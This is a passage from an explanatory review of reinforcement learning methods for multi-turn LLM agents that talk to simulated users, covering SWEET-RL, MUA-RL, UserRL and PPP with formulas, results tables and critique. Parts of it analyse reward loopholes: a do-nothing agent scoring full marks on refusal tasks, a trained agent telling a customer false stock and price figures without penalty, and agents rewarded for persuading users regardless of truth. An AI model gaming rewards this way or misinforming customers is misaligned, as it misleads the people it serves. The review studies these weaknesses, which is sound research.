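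Nobody labels individual turns. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, by maximising

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(h_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(h_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

where the plus sign marks the better conversation, $\beta$ sets the scale and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The formula only requires the better conversation to have the higher total. But over many pairs, the critic can lower its error by giving high scores to the kinds of turns that recur in successful conversations, and the reference solution helps it recognise them.

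Zhou and colleagues train the agent by sampling several new messages at points in recorded conversations. The critic ranks these messages, and the agent is trained with DPO to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This partly avoids the problem of stale recordings, because the critic can assess a new message without the collaborator's reply to it. However, the agent never interacts with a live simulated user during training, so it isn't trained on the new situations that its changed behavior leads to.

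SWEET-RL improved success rates in programming and win rates in design by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. With it, Llama-3.1-8B matched or exceeded GPT-4o. A critic trained without the reference solution was less useful. All of these scores come from tests with simulated collaborators that could see the exact solution, which a real client seldom has.

### A live customer and a database

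The agents in both of these projects wrote documents, code or answers. In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues trained agents that also had to operate a company's software for the customer. With their system, MUA-RL, they first gave each model a cold start in nine scenarios, such as a university registration desk and an anime database, then trained it with GRPO on τ-bench tasks using a pass-or-fail reward. They made 25 passes over the tasks in batches of 32, or about 130 updates.

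The largest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 47.6% to 72.6% on τ-bench retail and from 18.5% to 46.5% on airline, ahead of GPT-4.1's 66.5% and 42.5%. But the 165 training tasks were the benchmark's full set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so these scores measure performance on tasks the agent had practised. The retail and airline sections of τ²-bench only partly solve this problem, because they keep the same domains, though with corrected tasks, altered tools and stricter checks. Its telecom section is a better test of transfer, since neither the cold start nor the reinforcement learning included that domain. The model simulating the customer also changed, from GPT-4o in training to GPT-4.1 in testing, though two models from the same company may behave much alike.

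The technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training a large Chinese model by reinforcement learning with a simulated LLM user in the loop. The agent calls tools, talks to the user to get the complete task, and receives 1 for completing it with correctly formatted calls and 0 otherwise. This earlier report contradicts the claim by Zhao and colleagues, who cite it, that MUA-RL is the first work on tool-using agents to include a simulated LLM user in the reinforcement learning loop.

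An earlier paper, *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues, 2024), turned MultiWOZ into a tool-calling environment with GPT-4o as the customer. At each turn the agent tried alternative replies, and each continued as a separate conversation. When one branch made a correct tool call, the program dropped the others and continued from there. Training used the replies on the successful path as good examples and the rejected replies as bad ones. This raised the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B made every required call from 34% to 59%.

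Their comparison model learned through this same loop, using PPO on live conversations with the simulated customer, and reached 45%. The paper first appeared in September 2024, but the PPO comparison may have been added in a later revision. *CollabLLM* had also used live simulated users for reinforcement learning in February 2025, but its agents had no tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore contribute a detailed account of the method at three model sizes, including a test of what each stage of training adds.

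### Does a simple reward resist hacking?

Many systems that train agents to use tools give rewards for intermediate steps. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines a reward for keeping the state correct with a reward of up to 0.5 for making the right sequence of function calls. Partial rewards are attractive in GRPO because a near miss can receive a higher reward than a hopeless attempt, even when no attempt in the group succeeds.

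Zhao and colleagues argue against rewarding an agent for particular steps because it may stop trying other ways to solve the task. It could also earn rewards for well-formed tool calls without helping the user.

They did not train an agent on a composite reward for comparison, so their own experiments don't test this argument. Lattimer and colleagues provide some support for it, since they found that a cumulative reward encouraged the agent to make too many calls. They chose instead to reward each goal only once. But not every extra rule in a reward creates such an incentive. The format rule in *GLM-4.5* can only reduce the reward to 0, so the agent gets no reward for satisfying it without doing the task.

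The case for a simple reward is weaker for behavior that the program does not check. τ-bench requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as a stock count. Zhao and colleagues understandably dropped this requirement from the reward, because an agent that executed an order perfectly but didn't mention the stock count would have scored 0, the same as one that botched the order. But the agent then had no incentive to learn to tell customers these facts.

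In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange white earbuds, bought for $256.67, for blue ones. The customer asks the agent to check that the new pair costs no more, and to say so explicitly. Before training, the model picks a blue pair and changes the order without asking. The customer wanted a different pair, but the shop allows only one change, so the task fails.

The trained agent lists the options and waits for a clear yes, so it seems to have learned to follow the confirmation rule from the pass-or-fail reward. The program doesn't check for confirmation, so an agent that guessed correctly without asking would still have received the full reward, but guessing often leads to the wrong item.

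The trained agent also makes two false statements in that conversation. It tells the customer that three blue pairs are available when the database lists four, and that a pair at $242.92 is "slightly higher" in price than the original. It later corrects the price and announces a refund of $13.75 before making the change, but it would have received the same reward without the correction. This isn't reward hacking, because the mistakes didn't increase the agent's reward. They didn't reduce it either, so training did not discourage them.

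During training, the agents also called the calculator less often. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but their data could equally mean that arithmetic in the agents' messages matters little to the reward.

Tasks where the agent should refuse a request have a more direct loophole. The correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing gets a reward of 1. The agents also handed fewer customers over to human staff as training went on, which is some evidence that they did not drift toward doing nothing.

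Zhao and colleagues ran the benchmark with its official code, which still requires agents to give customers the facts that they had dropped from training. Scores rose substantially, so the agents can't have stopped informing customers altogether. But the paper gives no separate score for the tasks that require these facts, so it's unclear how much the agents lost on them, if anything.

### What the cold start added

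Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B leaving out each stage in turn. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the three domains of τ²-bench and in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose 800 tasks use other tools.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | Retail | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Cold start only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
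| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

In retail and airline, reinforcement learning alone did better than the cold start alone, and the combination did best. The 32B model evidently succeeded often enough at the start to learn without example conversations. The benefit of adding the cold start was fairly small in airline, at 4.4 points, or about nine of 200 conversations (50 tasks with four attempts each).

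In telecom, however, the cold start lowered the score by 5.5 points and the smaller models' scores by 6.4 and 10.1 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to habits that the models picked up from the example conversations and that did not suit a new domain. This is plausible because telecom customers have to operate the phone themselves, and an agent that has learned to do everything itself may be slow to give instructions.

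Reinforcement learning then raised the telecom score to 28.3%, although the agent practised only on retail and airline tasks. Imitation rewards the agent for reproducing every feature of the examples, including habits unrelated to success. A pass-or-fail reward depends only on the outcome, so the agent can drop habits that don't help. The share of a telecom task's final conditions that the 14-billion-parameter model met fell from 46.6% to 32.9% after the cold start and rose to 54.3% after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation.

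On telecom tasks, reinforcement learning mostly reversed the earlier drop in performance. The final scores were only 2.7 to 3.5 points higher than those of the untrained models, too small a gain to conclude that the agents learned to guide customers through repairs. The 32B model did about as well with reinforcement learning alone, at 28.1%, so the cold start seems to have made no lasting difference to its telecom score.

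The pattern is reversed on BFCL, where the cold start raised the score by 6.4 points and reinforcement learning alone barely changed it. The nine scenarios in the cold start probably taught the model to handle unfamiliar tools, while practice in one shop and one airline did not. The results in *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training agents on several tasks, also suggest that variety matters. Agents trained on one task transferred poorly to others, while a single agent trained on five nearly matched the specialist in each. AgentRL's Qwen models had no supervised warm-up, so the variety can come from the reinforcement learning itself.

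How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on how much supervised training came before it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) used language models to expand about 5,000 conversations, similar to those in τ-bench, into 90,000. Supervised training on these raised Qwen3-8B's average score on τ²-bench retail and airline from 23.8% to 49.3%. A subsequent round of reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which o4-mini simulated the environment and judged whether the agent had succeeded, added only 1.7 points.

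MUA-RL's 8B model averaged 34.4% on the same two domains, so a large supervised stage can achieve more than a small one followed by reinforcement learning, at least in domains that the supervised examples cover. Because o4-mini also assigned the reward, errors in its verdicts, as well as the strength of the supervised model, could explain the small gain from GRPO. MUA-RL's 32B model did not need a cold start in retail and airline, whereas *UserRL* (2025) reports that one was critical for sustained improvement across its more varied set of simulated users.

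## Turn-level rewards and trajectory scores in UserRL

Zhao and colleagues gave their agents one reward at the end of each conversation. *UserRL*, which Cheng Qian and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois published in September 2025, uses tasks in which an agent can also earn rewards during the conversation, for example by asking about a traveller's preferences. GRPO compares whole rollouts, so the researchers had to choose how to combine the rewards within each rollout into one trajectory-level score. They also had to decide whether to give every turn of a good rollout the same credit. They trained the same models with several combinations of these choices and compared the results.

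### Eight environments, three operations

The tasks come from eight environments, called "gyms" after a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning. An asterisk marks the three not used for training.

| Environment | The agent's task | What earns a reward | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Learn a traveller's preferences and recommend bookings | 0.2 for a useful question or search, 0.8 for an acceptable option, 1 for the best | 471 |
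| TauGym | Serve the retail and airline customers of τ-bench | Completing the task | 165 |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule that turns four numbers into one | The right result for a test case | 78 |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a mysterious story | Each improvement on the agent's best explanation so far | 48 |
| PersuadeGym | Talk the user out of a strongly held opinion | One sixth for each step towards strong disagreement | 42 |
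| SearchGym* | Answer general questions with a web search | The right answer | 125 |
| TelepathyGym* | Guess what the user is thinking of | The right guess | 41 |
| IntentionGym* | Find out what a vague request leaves unsaid | 0.4, 0.7 or 1 for a missing detail, depending on its importance | 40 |

TravelGym is an adaptation of *UserBench* (2025), a benchmark that treats the user as a black box whose wishes the agent has to infer.

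The agent has one tool with three operations. Action sends a message to the user, Search retrieves information, and Answer submits a solution. All the environments share this format, but Search in TauGym lists the shop's software tools, and Answer runs one of them. PersuadeGym allows only Action.

A language model writes most of the user's replies in free text, and fixed rules convert the agent's progress into rewards. In several environments, these rules start from a language model's verdict, although Qian and colleagues describe the scoring as strictly rule-based. Their description is accurate for FunctionGym, where a program does the arithmetic and no language model plays the user. IntentionGym, by contrast, makes two separate calls to the model. One writes the user's reply and isn't given the list of missing details, so the user can't simply recite it. The other checks which details the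 agent's question covered.

PersuadeGym uses a single model call to produce both the simulated user's reply and the user's new position on a seven-step scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", so the same model plays the user and grades the agent. The agent earns a reward for changing the user's mind whether or not the user was wrong.

### A game in which questions earn nothing

In TelepathyGym, suppose the user is thinking of the Eiffel Tower and the agent knows only that the target is a landmark. The agent uses Action to ask whether the landmark is in Europe, and the user replies "Yes". It then asks whether the landmark existed before 1800, and the user replies "No". The prompt allows the user to reply only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The agent then uses Answer to submit "the Eiffel Tower", and a language model confirms that this matches the target.

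The turn rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The two questions eliminated most of the world's landmarks but earned no reward, the same as a wrong guess or an irrelevant question. Taking another turn carries no penalty. The game continues until the agent guesses correctly or reaches the cap of 16 turns used in these experiments.

### Four ways to treat a turn

Let $r_t$ be the reward that the environment gives at turn $t$ of a rollout with $T$ turns. A turn-level scheme converts it into a new value $\tilde r_t$, which all the tokens in that turn share. *UserRL* defines four such schemes:

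- Naive: $\tilde r_t = r_t$
- Equalized: $\tilde r_t = c$, the same constant for every turn
- Reward-to-go: $\tilde r_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t} r_j$
- Exponential mapping: $\tilde r_t = 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\dfrac{1-e^{-k r_t}}{1-e^{-k}}$

In the experiments, the discount $\gamma$ was 0.8 and $k$ was 2. The schemes treat the three turns of the Eiffel Tower game as follows:

| Scheme | First question | Second question | Correct guess |
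|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Reward-to-go | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Exponential mapping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reward-to-go passes credit back from the guess to the questions that came before it, reducing it by 20% at each step. Exponential mapping gives every turn at least 0.5 and increases small rewards, so the 0.2 for a useful question in TravelGym becomes about 0.69. Training with the naive scheme soon collapsed because too many turns had a reward of zero, and Qian and colleagues left that scheme out of their main comparison.

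### Two ways to score a conversation

The trajectory-level score is either the plain sum of the turn rewards or a discounted sum:

$$R^{\mathrm{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R^{\mathrm{r2g}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

The discounted sum is also called reward-to-go, because it equals the reward-to-go of the first turn.

Suppose a group contains two rollouts of the same task. One earns its point on the third turn, with rewards (0, 0, 1), and the other on the first, with rewards (1, 0, 0). Under the plain sum, both score 1, so both advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. With a discount of 0.8, the slower rollout scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the faster one scores 1. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are −1 and +1.

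The slow rollout gets −1 even though it succeeded. In a group of two, any difference in score produces advantages of −1 and +1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The effect is milder when the group also contains failures. If two more rollouts fail and score 0, the fast success gets +1.37, the slow one +0.54 and each failure −0.96. Under the plain sum, the same four rollouts would get +1, +1, −1 and −1.

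The discount also affects when a question is worth asking. One more turn multiplies the eventual reward by 0.8, so an extra question raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of success by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to over 50%. With the older telephone-service reward, any increase over five percentage points was enough. Unlike that reward, the discounted score doesn't encourage an agent with no chance of success to end the conversation early. But the discount is steep, so a point earned on the tenth turn is worth only 0.13.

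### How to read "equalized"

The published formula for the advantage of a token in turn $t$ of rollout $i$ is

$$A = \frac{\tilde r^{(i)}_t - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the trajectory-level scores in the group, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Qian and colleagues say that the equalized scheme mirrors the original GRPO, but this isn't true if $c$ is one fixed number. With $c = 1$, every token in both of the rollouts above would get (1 − 0.82)/0.18 = +1. The slow rollout would receive the same encouragement as the fast one, and in a larger group so would the failures.

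The formula reduces to GRPO if $c$ is the rollout's own trajectory-level score. The slow rollout then gets (0.64 − 0.82)/0.18 = −1 on every turn, and the fast one gets +1.

The software may instead calculate the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage and then multiply it by $\tilde r_t$, which also gives GRPO when $c = 1$. Two remarks in the paper suggest this. A caption describes the turn-level rewards as scaled and integrated with a trajectory-level score, and the discussion of the naive scheme says that turns with zero reward get zero advantage, whereas the printed formula would give such a turn −0.82/0.18, or about −4.6, in the example. The *InfoPO* paper (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a later training method on the same environments, also lists UserRL among the methods that combine all rewards into a single score for each trajectory.

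On either reading, "equalized" means plain GRPO, which gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. The other schemes would behave differently under the two readings. If the software multiplies, turn-level reward-to-go gives zero weight to every turn of a rollout that earned nothing, so the agent would learn from its successes but would never be discouraged from repeating its complete failures.

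### Training and results

Qian and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the cold start, GPT-4o played both agent and user in the five training environments, and the best-scoring conversations became the examples. The main text gives 1,000 examples per environment, but the appendix gives 1,000 in total. The appendix is probably right, since each of the five environments has fewer than 1,000 training tasks.

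The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks, attempting each one eight times per pass for 15 passes, with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. Training included no penalty for moving away from the original model. Each run took about a day and a half on eight H200 GPUs. In the tests, GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-32B as the simulated user.

The table shows the average score over all eight environments.

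| Turn-level scheme | Trajectory-level score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equalized | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The untrained 4B model scored 0.293 and the untrained 32B model only 0.313, so training a small model helped far more than using a larger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest commercial models at the time, scored 0.470, and GPT-4o scored 0.445.

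With equalized turns, changing the trajectory-level score from the sum to reward-to-go added about 0.06 for both models. Changing the turn-level scheme made a difference of at most 0.04, and the two more elaborate schemes ranked differently for the two models. Qian and colleagues conclude that the trajectory-level score matters more. The evidence is reasonable but thin, because they tried the sum with only one turn-level scheme and give a single result for each setting. Results in individual environments are also noisy. In TauGym, the 8B agent completed 35 tasks when trained on the sum and 30 when trained with reward-to-go, while the 4B agent completed 22 and 33.

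It is surprising that the discount helped, because in most of the environments the test score is the plain sum of the turn rewards, which is what the weaker setting was trained on. The more likely explanation is that the discount breaks ties between attempts that earn the same total. Qian and colleagues suggest instead that reward-to-go better captures the value of intermediate steps that lead to a reward. But the discounted score gives no credit to an unrewarded question, and penalizes it for delaying the reward.

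### What the average hides

The average of 0.565 combines environments that use different scales, so it is not a success rate. In TelepathyGym, a score of 0.561 means the agent guessed 23 of the 41 targets. In IntentionGym, the agent earns a reward for each missing detail it uncovers, so the same agent scored 1.82. TravelGym gives 0.8 for an acceptable option that isn't the best.

The average also weights each environment by its number of test cases, and TravelGym has 471 of the 1,010. The 8B agent scored 0.573 there, against 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the remaining 539 cases, the trained agent averaged 0.558 and Gemini 0.578. The agent's overall lead over Gemini therefore comes entirely from TravelGym, where it had trained on hundreds of similar tasks. Without TravelGym, it still leads the agent trained on the sum, which averaged 0.510 on the other cases.

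Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old baseline. Kong and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash on TravelGym, and it scored 0.574 without any training on that environment, though with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user.

TauGym scores are low for every model, most likely because of the interface. The tasks and scoring rules are the same as in τ-bench, but the agent has to look up the shop's tools with Search and then write each call as text inside Answer. GPT-4.1 passed well over half of the original τ-bench tasks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but only 10.9% in TauGym when Kong and colleagues ran it. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed 3% of TauGym tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 21%, which would be odd if the score mainly measured how well a model handles customers. Qian and colleagues also mention that models may have seen the original benchmark during training.

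The three environments that the agents hadn't trained in are a better test of how far the training generalises. The best 4B agent improved a great deal in familiar environments, from 0.141 to 0.509 in TravelGym and from 0.036 to 0.200 in TauGym. In the unfamiliar ones, it guessed 25 targets in TelepathyGym instead of 20, answered 108 questions in SearchGym instead of 107, and rose from 1.74 to 1.81 in IntentionGym. Its results there didn't get worse, but most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the environments it trained in.

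### With and without a cold start

Qian and colleagues also trained both models without the cold start, using equalized turn rewards and the reward-to-go trajectory score. These agents levelled off early at a lower reward than the agents with a cold start, which began higher and kept improving. In some environments, the agents with a cold start ended with more than twice the score. The same comparison with exponential mapping gave a similar result.

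The project's web page, also titled *UserRL*, explains that GRPO needs differences within a group, and a model that can't yet hold a basic conversation rarely produces them. The choice of cold-start examples may have added to the problem, because they came from the tasks that GPT-4o had handled best, which probably left harder ones for reinforcement learning.

However, the web page's claim that a cold start is "not optional" is too strong. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in these environments with UserRL's best reward setting and no cold start, using GPT-4o-mini as the user. At the start of training, about 42% of the groups in these environments were ties, so most still contained a difference to learn from. The agent's TravelGym score rose from 0.277 to 0.538. In TauGym, though, it reached only 0.053, compared with 0.200 for Qian and colleagues' 4B agent with a cold start. The two studies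 used different simulated users, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that example conversations help most where the agent has to learn an awkward interface before it can get any reward. Zhao and colleagues' 32B model, which didn't need example conversations in retail and airline, could already operate τ-bench's ordinary tools.

It is harder to tell how much of the final performance comes from imitating GPT-4o. The training curves rise after the cold start, but the test compares reinforcement learning with and without the cold start and doesn't include an agent that had only the cold start.

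### A different user in training

Qian and colleagues estimate that one training run can require up to four million replies from the simulated user (about 2,000 tasks, 15 passes through them, eight attempts at each task per pass and 16 turns per attempt). They therefore used Qwen3-32B, an open model they could run themselves, as the simulated user in training and kept GPT-4o for the tests.

UserRL also trained both models with GPT-4o as the simulated user, to see how much performance was lost by training with a different one. The agents trained with GPT-4o generally did better in the tests, though the gap between the training curves was small. GPT-4o may work better for training because it follows its instructions more closely. But it also played the user in the tests, so these agents may have just adapted to it. Testing both sets of agents with a third model as the user would help distinguish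 these explanations.

Agents trained with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user still performed well when GPT-4o took that role, and Qian and colleagues conclude that cheap simulators are good enough for training. But the change of user was mild, because GPT-4o played the same kind of person, with the same prompts and scoring rules. In TelepathyGym, either model could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", and in FunctionGym the replies came from a program.

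### Do the agents use their turns well?

Qian and colleagues used two measures of how agents use their turns. "Effective turns" is the number of turns up to the last one that earned a reward. "Time-weighted performance" is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at turn $i$ multiplied by $1/(i+1)$, so earlier rewards count more.

| Model | Effective turns | Time-weighted performance |
|---|---|---|
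| Qwen3-8B, equalized, reward-to-go | 6.65 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-8B, equalized, sum | 6.18 | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.77 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4o | 3.41 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 2.81 | 0.285 |

The untrained Qwen models typically earned no reward after the first two or three turns. The trained agents kept making progress for longer. More effective turns are not always better, however, because an agent that finishes everything on the third turn has fewer than one that takes six to do the same work.

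Time-weighted performance is easier to interpret, and every agent trained with the reward-to-go score did better on it than the same-size agent trained on the sum. Some of this gain was expected because the measure and the training score both favour early rewards. But the best 8B agent also earned rewards early without giving up the later ones.

Favoring speed can still backfire. Kong and colleagues found that agents trained with this setting and no cold start kept shortening their conversations and often acted before they had enough information. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that while repeated questions annoy people, an agent that hurries may never find out what the user wants.

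### Five students as users

For a small test with people, Qian and colleagues recruited five doctoral students in computer science as unpaid volunteers. The students took over the user's role in TurtleGym and TelepathyGym and divided the tasks among themselves. They knew the correct answers, judged the agent's questions and guesses, and were told not to reveal the solution directly.

The agents did better with the students than with GPT-4o. In TelepathyGym, the 4B and 8B agents each guessed 32 of the 41 targets with the students, compared with 25 and 23 with GPT-4o. In TurtleGym, the 4B agent scored 0.295 with the students and 0.184 with GPT-4o.

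This may be because, in the conversation logs, GPT-4o gave one-word replies while the students often added hints. One student told the agent that the event it was looking for "kind of happens in the past, but not that far". Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that people instinctively treat an agent as a collaborator. That may be so, but GPT-4o could not have added hints, because its prompt allowed only three replies. The students also knew that they were helping to test an agent in a game.

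The test shows that the agents could use freely worded answers from people, even in TelepathyGym, where they had never trained. But the students' hints made the games easier, so the test can't show that the agents serve people better than they serve simulated users. Overly forthcoming simulated users have a similar effect, and in *UserProxyBench* they saved the agent about one tool call per successful task. To find out whether the agents themselves coped better with people, the researchers would have needed some games in which the students replied only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

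They also didn't test an untrained model with the same students, so the results don't show how much the training contributed. The hints might have helped an untrained model just as much. The students also had no needs of their own. They were guarding a known answer, unlike a user who wants a hotel but isn't sure what matters most. The writers who tried CollabLLM's assistant were at least working on their own documents.

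### Why simple turn rules fall short

The equalized scheme did at least as well as the alternatives, although it does not distinguish good turns from bad ones. Qian and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the other schemes. Exponential mapping gives 0.5 to every turn that earned nothing, so an insightful question and an irrelevant one get equal credit. Reward-to-go assumes that the turns closest to a reward contributed most, but the decisive step may have come much earlier.

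The Eiffel Tower game has this problem. Asking whether the landmark is in Europe eliminates a large share of the possibilities. If the agent then wastes its second turn by asking whether the landmark is famous, reward-to-go gives 0.64 to the good question and 0.8 to the wasted one. Both rules depend only on the size and timing of the rewards, not on what the agent asked or what it learned from the reply.

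Their results therefore don't imply that crediting individual turns is pointless. Takanobu and colleagues' learned reward, for example, worked better when the agent received it turn by turn. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, report that plain PPO, whose critic can credit individual turns, averaged 0.568 with a 7B model on seven of these environments, compared with 0.508 for UserRL's method. (They took the UserRL figure from Kong and colleagues instead of running it themselves, so the training conditions may have differed.)

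Qian and colleagues doubt that any universal rule will work, because a useful intermediate step in a guessing game has little in common with one in a travel booking. They recommend reward signals that are either tailored to the environment or learned by a model, and that account for how each turn contributed to the final result.

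## Vague users and rewards for asking well

UserRL's discounted score applies the same discount for every extra turn, however hard the agent's question is to answer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the penalty depend on how much effort a question requires from the user. Their environment, UserVille, which appeared in November 2025, has simulated users who make vague requests and have preferences about how the agent should question them. The training method, PPP, rewards productivity (doing the task), proactivity (asking good questions) and personalisation (respecting the user's preferences).

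### A bug report in eleven words

Benchmark tasks usually contain all the information an agent needs, but real requests often don't. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task and keep at most one key detail. Most of their experiments used SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the rewriting cut the average report from 194 words to 11. They also used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching through documents. One question described an author's career, an article with eight co-authors and the article's funding. The vague version was "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

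In training, GPT-5-Nano plays the simulated user, which still has the precise version. In one conversation, the user complains only that removing a column from a time series gives a confusing error. The agent tries to reproduce the error, fails, and asks which operations led to it. The user explains that they had marked two columns as required and then removed one of them, and the agent fixes the bug.

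To save computing time, the agents in the software experiments trained on the simpler task of listing the functions that need changing. Their F1 score is 100% for exactly the right list and lower if functions are missing or extra ones are included. Agents that couldn't ask questions scored 64.5% with precise reports and 44.1% with vague ones. Letting an untrained model ask questions didn't help, because it used them poorly.

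Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences. Twelve appear in training, and most of these are things a real user might plausibly want, such as short questions, multiple-choice questions, or no questions at all. The eight held out for testing are mostly rules about how a question is worded or formatted. One user accepts questions only in Italian, another wants them in capital letters, and a third expects a joke. The held-out set therefore tests the agent's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions about form more than its ability to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of person.

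### The price of a question

The simulated user sorts the agent's questions into three classes. A low-effort question can be answered from the precise request. A medium-effort question asks for information the request doesn't contain, so the user thinks about it and then replies that they don't know. A high-effort question would require the user to do work, such as consulting documentation or debugging code.

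The reward for a rollout is a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

$R_{\text{effort}}$ is +0.05 if all the agent's questions were low-effort. Otherwise, the agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. $R_{\text{preference}}$ is +0.05 if the agent followed the user's preference, and otherwise a penalty that varies with the preference. The penalty is 0.1 for asking a long-winded question of a user who likes short ones, and 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions.

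Suppose the agent gets 0.6 for the task and follows the preference. If it asks one low-effort question, its reward is 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70. With one medium-effort question, the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55, and with one high-effort question, it is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The agent can't be sure in advance whether the user has the answer. If the chance is even and a question the user can't answer would count as medium-effort, asking increases the expected reward when the answer would raise the task score by more than 0.05. That threshold rises to 0.45 if the question would count as high-effort. Both figures assume that an agent earns no bonus for staying silent. The reward therefore favours trying to work out technical details from the code before asking about them.

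The learning algorithm is a variant of GRPO that limits each rollout's reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group's average. Bonuses therefore don't raise the reward for a perfect solution, and once penalties have reduced the reward to 0, further bad questions don't lower it.

Sun and colleagues chose the sizes of the effort bonus and penalties by experiment. Without either, an agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and only 51% were good. The penalties cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. Adding the bonus raised the number to 1.10 and the share of good ones to 93%, so the bonus seems to keep the agent from becoming too cautious about asking.

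### What each reward changed

The table shows the results of training Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, with different parts of the reward. The middle columns are results on SWE-Bench with vague requests. The last column averages all three measures over both benchmarks.

| Rewards used in training | Functions found (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
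| None | 38.6% | 43.7% | 69.1% | 45.3 |
| Task | 56.8% | 42.5% | 57.4% | 45.0 |
| Task and preference | 53.4% | 37.8% | 94.2% | 55.1 |
| Task and effort | 55.5% | 87.2% | 47.3% | 53.2 |
| All three | 56.3% | 75.6% | 89.3% | 62.0 |

Training on task success alone improved the task score as much as the full reward did, but the agent gradually stopped respecting users' preferences. Without the preference reward, the same happened with held-out preferences. The average score on these began to fall after about 100 of the 200 training steps, and compliance with a user who wanted questions in JSON dropped from nearly 100% to about 30%.

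With the full reward, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer, apparently because the agent started asking more questions before it learned which ones to ask. Without the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing. That agent also found slightly fewer of the right functions, perhaps because it asked poor questions instead of investigating.

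The fully trained agent asked at least one question about every vague bug report, up from half before training, but seldom asked about precise ones.

GPT-5 averaged only 40.4, mostly because of the choice of measures. It found functions about as well as the trained agent, at 55.8%, but lost points on effort and preferences, which the other agent had been trained on. The effort measure also depends on the model that applies it. With the same trained agent, the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 75% with GPT-4o as the simulated user to 89% with GPT-5.

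The agent's skill at asking questions carried over to fixing bugs, a task it hadn't trained on. On 100 vague bug reports, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On the original, precise reports, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%. That drop could be due to chance, but the results on precise reports don't suggest that the training made the agent a better programmer.

### Thirty-three programmers

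Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three anonymous agents on the same 100 bugs, for a total of 300 sessions. Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall score of 3.75, the untrained Seed model 3.45, and GPT-5 3.79. They judged that the PPP agent solved 71% of the problems, the untrained model 70%, and GPT-5 85%. Since the PPP agent and the untrained model solved about the same share, participants seem to have preferred the PPP agent for how it communicated.

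It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two. Participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. But some complained that it asked too many questions, repeated itself or was too general, and it sometimes kept asking for details they couldn't supply.

The agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although such questions had almost disappeared in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. A language model can find a detail in a 194-word report instantly, while a person has to read the report, understand the question and type an answer. The participants could also see the full bug report and the correct repair, so like the simulated user, they had answers at hand that a person reporting a new bug would not.

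### Other ways to score a question

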